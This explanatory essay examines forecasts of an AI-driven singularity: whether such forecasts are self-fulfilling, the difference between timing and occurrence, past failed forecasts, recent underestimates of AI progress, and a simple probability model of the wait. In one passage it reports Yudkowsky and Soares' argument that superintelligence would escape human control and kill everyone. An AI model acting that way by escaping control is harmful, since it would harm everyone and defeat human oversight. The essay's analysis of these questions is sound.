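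Forecasts of rapid progress can also make people want to slow it down. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for slowing down because they expected AI research to accelerate. Altman wrote in 2021, as quoted by Fisher and Severini, that technological progress would lead to an "unstoppable" future, but five years later he said it might be necessary to pace AI development. So it is unclear whether predictions of a singularity have so far brought one closer.

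The best reply to Fisher and Severini is that a forecast can be true whatever its effects. If a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run and the bank fails, the rumour was true. Someone forecasting a transition should treat belief in it as one more cause, like money or chips. That belief is widespread among the people who run AI companies, which makes the forecast more likely to be right.

Belief can attract investors and researchers, but it can't raise physical limits or make ideas easier to find. The reply also supports only the claim that a transition is likely, not that it is unavoidable. If rivals race mainly because each expects the others to, each could stop once it had a reliable way to check that the others had stopped too.

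## Is the open question when, rather than whether?

Many people who want to stop AI development doubt that anyone can stop it permanently. If they are right, the only open question about a transition might be when it happens.

It can be reasonable to be more certain that an event will happen than when. An atom of uranium-238 will decay, but no physicist can predict the date. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call the first kind of prediction an easy call and the second a hard call. Adler explains in a review of the book that an easy call is about where a process ends up, whatever route it takes. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt and the chess program Stockfish will beat you, although nobody can predict the path of each molecule or list the program's moves in advance. The arrival date of superintelligence is a hard call because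 small accidents could change it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will escape human control and kill everyone. They treat this as an easy call, but it is a narrower claim than "when, not whether", because they don't argue that anyone is certain to build it soon. They propose a treaty to restrict the research, but they don't claim that "the clock on superhuman minds can be stopped indefinitely".

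Their main example is the physicist Leo Szilard. According to *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?*, on the book's website, he was the first to realise, in 1933, that nuclear chain reactions are possible. He warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the same site, points out that he couldn't have said the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

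In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work) generalises from such cases. It argues that scientists have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when the breakthrough will come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. People have been predicting for half a century that fusion power is twenty years away.

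These examples are evidence of feasibility, but a feasible technology, such as human cloning, may never arrive. The examples also come from memorable cases, since few people keep records of inventions that were confidently predicted but came to nothing.

### A known cause and no rival

An outcome is easier to foresee than its date if a known cause keeps pushing towards it and nothing else can happen first that would rule it out. Warm water keeps heating the ice cube until it melts, and only putting the cup in a freezer would prevent that. Nothing is likely to prevent the uranium atom from decaying.

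Szilard's prediction became easy to make only gradually. In 1933 he saw that a chain reaction would run if some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, but he didn't know whether such an element existed. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and within months Szilard and others had found that a splitting uranium atom releases about two neutrons. This made it clear that a chain reaction was possible, though a bomb still depended on governments paying for it.

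The AI feedback loop has a similar threshold, r = 1, but estimates of r still fall on both sides of it. We know the cause in outline, as Szilard did in 1933, but nobody has yet measured r well enough to settle whether it exceeds 1. Human extinction or a lasting ban could also prevent a singularity. Von Foerster and his students also had a plausible cause for faster population growth, but people began having smaller families before growth could reach a singularity.

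### Dates that have passed and dates that haven't

| Forecast | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and his students (1960): infinite population on 13 November 2026 | A hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of population estimates | Failed |
| Stine (1961): near-infinite travel speed by 1982 | A curve through the top speeds of successive vehicles | Failed |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Steady progress in computer hardware | It did not come before 2005; four years remain |
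| Kurzweil (1999): AI at human level by 2029 | Computing power per dollar, compared with an estimate for the brain | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity in 2045 | The same trend, continued | Open |
| Roodman (2020): infinite world output, with a median date of 2047 | A random growth model fitted to output since 10,000 BC | Open, but recent growth is well below the fitted curve |

The two forecasts whose dates have passed both failed, but this is less damning than it sounds because they predicted literal infinities and would have failed whatever happened to technology. The four forecasts that are still open haven't succeeded yet, and they aren't four independent reasons to expect something before 2050, because Vinge and Kurzweil relied on much the same hardware trends.

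Vinge named calendar years, 2005 and 2030, to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can never fail if people renew it every year. Vinge was less careful in his abstract, where he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023.

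### Do forecasters want to live to see it?

Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates that let them witness the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected colleagues' public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that she plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the forecasters would turn 70, and that the two matched. Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, most favourable predictions about future technology fall just before the latest date the forecaster could still be alive.

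His evidence was anecdotal, and an attempt to confirm the law failed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of AI with the forecasters' expected lifespans. The dates were spread widely, many long before the end of the forecaster's expected life and many long after, rather than clustered around it as the law in its strict form would require. Survey data also give the law little support. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, those with more experience expected AI slightly later, if anything, though they should expect it sooner if researchers predict AI for about the time they retire.

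The forecasters in the table don't fit well either. Stine would have been in his early fifties at the date he forecast for infinitely fast travel, and von Foerster would have turned 115 on his predicted doomsday. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been in his mid-eighties at the end of his range. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, but he hopes medicine will keep him alive much longer, so his own estimate of his lifespan may not constrain his forecasts much.

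A looser version, that most forecasters expect to live to see the event, is hard to test, because a 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years is predicting it within their lifetime whether or not they hope for it. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. This is the rolling date Platt complained about, and it is a better reason to distrust the forecasts than the forecasters' ages.

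### When nearly everyone was too slow

In the past few years, predicted dates have mostly been too late, whereas wishful thinking should make them too early. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049, 28 years away. A year later its date was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033, only ten years away.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts from various groups, as well as Todd's own.

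| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
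| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate forecasters of AI progress. They gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

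These misses are less independent than they look in a list. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's numbers were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who underestimated that pace would have predicted progress that was too slow for most of the items in the table. The forecasters were also right about GDP and employment, which are more closely tied to a transition in technology as a whole than a mathematics score is.

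Still, Todd's evidence is a reason to doubt that a distant date is the cautious choice. Expert forecasts have put AI advances decades later than they actually came, an error that sceptics rarely consider.

### What the current forecasters mean

Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 report by The Free Press Journal. MIRI notes that in February 2024 he put "AGI-like systems" at around 2030, so his estimate is now a year or two earlier. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As one test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

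Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November 2026 report by Digg. By this he means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower bar than Einstein. Unlike most dates in this field, Legg's has hardly moved since 2011, when it was also about 2028.

The usual contrast is with a much later date from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its 2,778 respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and do so more cheaply. That date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the 2023 survey the most recent large one as of early 2026, and adds that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s.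 AI Impacts has since released a survey from December 2024, the source of the 2054 estimate in Todd's table.

Beating everyone at everything is much harder than matching a typical person, so part of the gap between Legg and the survey comes from their different definitions. But the respondents' answers were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, the median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but AI Impacts asked when machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not anyone adopted them.

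AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption is sensible for a question about timing, but it leaves out much of the question of whether a singularity will happen at all. The 2047 date does not show how likely the researchers thought a war or a ban would be.

Researchers have rarely asked forecasters about acceleration itself. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both figures look low, given the superforecasters' recent record and METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. But people who give a threefold speed-up a one-in-five chance don't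 think timing is the only open question.

Many AI researchers talk as if the open question is when. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all but two participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast. Participants may have been willing to speculate about an intelligence explosion without expecting one, and the two exceptions mainly disliked the term.

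### How a later date becomes a lower chance

Timing and occurrence are separate only if nothing can permanently prevent the transition. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that it happens and a chance d that something rules it out for good. If neither occurs, the next year brings the same chances again. The probability that the transition ever comes is then

h + (1 − h − d)h + (1 − h − d)²h + … = h/(h + d).

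The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly chance of the transition (h) | Yearly chance of permanent prevention (d) | Chance within a century | Chance that it ever comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 87% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 81% | 91% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 17% | 50% |

Two forecasters might agree that d is 0.2 per cent but disagree about h. One thinks the transition is fairly close and sets h at 2 per cent, while the other thinks it is remote and sets h at 0.2 per cent. Their estimates imply a 91 per cent and a 50 per cent chance, respectively, that the transition will ever happen, so they disagree about whether it will happen, even if they describe their disagreement as one about timing.

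Whether a transition ever comes depends on the ratio of h to d. To be 95 per cent sure of one, someone has to think h is at least 19 times d. Faster AI progress of the kind Todd describes raises h, so it makes an eventual transition more likely. Lowering d would do the same. If d, the yearly risk of permanent prevention, fell quickly enough, even a long wait would only slightly reduce the chance of a transition.

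The formula also assumes that the transition is possible. If a low ceiling on technology rules it out, it will never happen, and a long wait without a transition is evidence of such a ceiling. Suppose someone starts out 80 per cent sure that a transition is possible, expects a 2 per cent chance of it each year if so, and ignores the possibility of prevention. After 50 years without one, they should be only 59 per cent sure that it is possible, and after a century 35 per cent. Someone who treats every missed date as a mere delay, and never becomes less confident, is ignoring this evidence.

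### Certain to come, with an infinite average wait

Uncertainty about the growth exponent has a stranger effect, which Li and colleagues work out for the standard model of AI research. In that model software has a growth rate proportional to A^e, where e = λ − β, and it explodes if e is above zero (that is, if r is above 1). In the smooth version, the wait is

1/(ge),

where g is the growth rate at the start. If software starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months and e is 0.39, the central value used earlier, the wait is about 17 months. (The earlier figure of 19 months assumed that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. Here growth speeds up during that doubling too.) If e is a tenth as large, the wait is 14 years. If it is a hundredth as large, the wait is 139 years.

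Now suppose that e is definitely positive, so the explosion is certain, but that every value between 0 and 0.39 is equally likely. There is a 90 per cent chance that e is in the top nine-tenths of that range, where the waits run from 17 months to 14 years. There is a 9 per cent chance that it is in the top nine-tenths of what remains, where the waits are ten times as long, and the range can be divided this way forever. Each band is a tenth as likely as the one before and has waits ten times as long, so each adds the same amount, about 38 months, to the average wait. Because there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that the wait is under three years.

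Li and colleagues prove this for any distribution that gives some weight to values of e right next to the threshold, whether or not chance affects the timing of discoveries. They illustrate it with one of the ranges for r that Chan and colleagues report, 0.73 to 2.09. On their assumptions, there is about a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. For long waits, the chance of exceeding a given length only halves when that length doubles.

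An average date is therefore useless here, and a forecaster should give a median and a range. Calling the explosion "certain" is also misleading in practice, because the mathematics assumes that nothing prevents it. If e were 0.0039 and d were 0.2 per cent, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that something permanently prevented the explosion during the 139-year wait.

Even someone who knew e exactly couldn't predict the exact date, because discoveries come at random. If each discovery doubles the quality of the software, the earlier range of 10 to 32 months shrinks to two to seven months once a doubling takes only one month. Relative to the time left, the range stays just as wide.

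That fits MIRI's expectation that the timing will stay about as uncertain as it is now until superintelligence is imminent, and it supports MIRI's advice to act before the date is clear. In the same example, a government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example begins at 4.5 months, so this government would already be late.

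### Could anything prove the claim wrong?

As with Good's ultraintelligent machine, a missed date cannot refute the claim that a transition will come eventually. Human extinction would refute it, but no one would be left to observe that. Other evidence can still make the claim less likely, such as a measurement of r well below 1 or a proof that technology has a low ceiling.

The claim is testable only if it includes a definition of the event, a latest date and a probability. Kurzweil has given part of his forecast this form. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, each of three judges spends two hours with each candidate. If Kurzweil wins, it would show that machines can pass for people in conversation, but not that technology in general had begun to change much faster.

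MIRI says it would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away. That suggests a rough deadline in the mid-2040s, though "surprised" could mean that MIRI puts the chance of a later arrival at 20 per cent or at 1 per cent.

Legg's 65 per cent is more precise, and one can calculate in advance how strongly the result will count for or against it. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, Legg will have given that outcome 13 times the probability that a sceptic who puts the chance at 5 per cent did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome 2.7 times the probability Legg did. A miss would therefore be only moderate evidence against Legg, and it would provide little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s.

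Forecasters can also name signs to look for along the way. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work, and he expected real technological unemployment to follow. Unlike most forecasters, he also named a sign that there would be no singularity: hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. It didn't level off, so his forecast passed that test, but large-scale unemployment hasn't appeared.

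Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. If the companies do, outsiders might not see the signs, and the forecast event could happen inside a company some time before anyone outside could check the forecasts.
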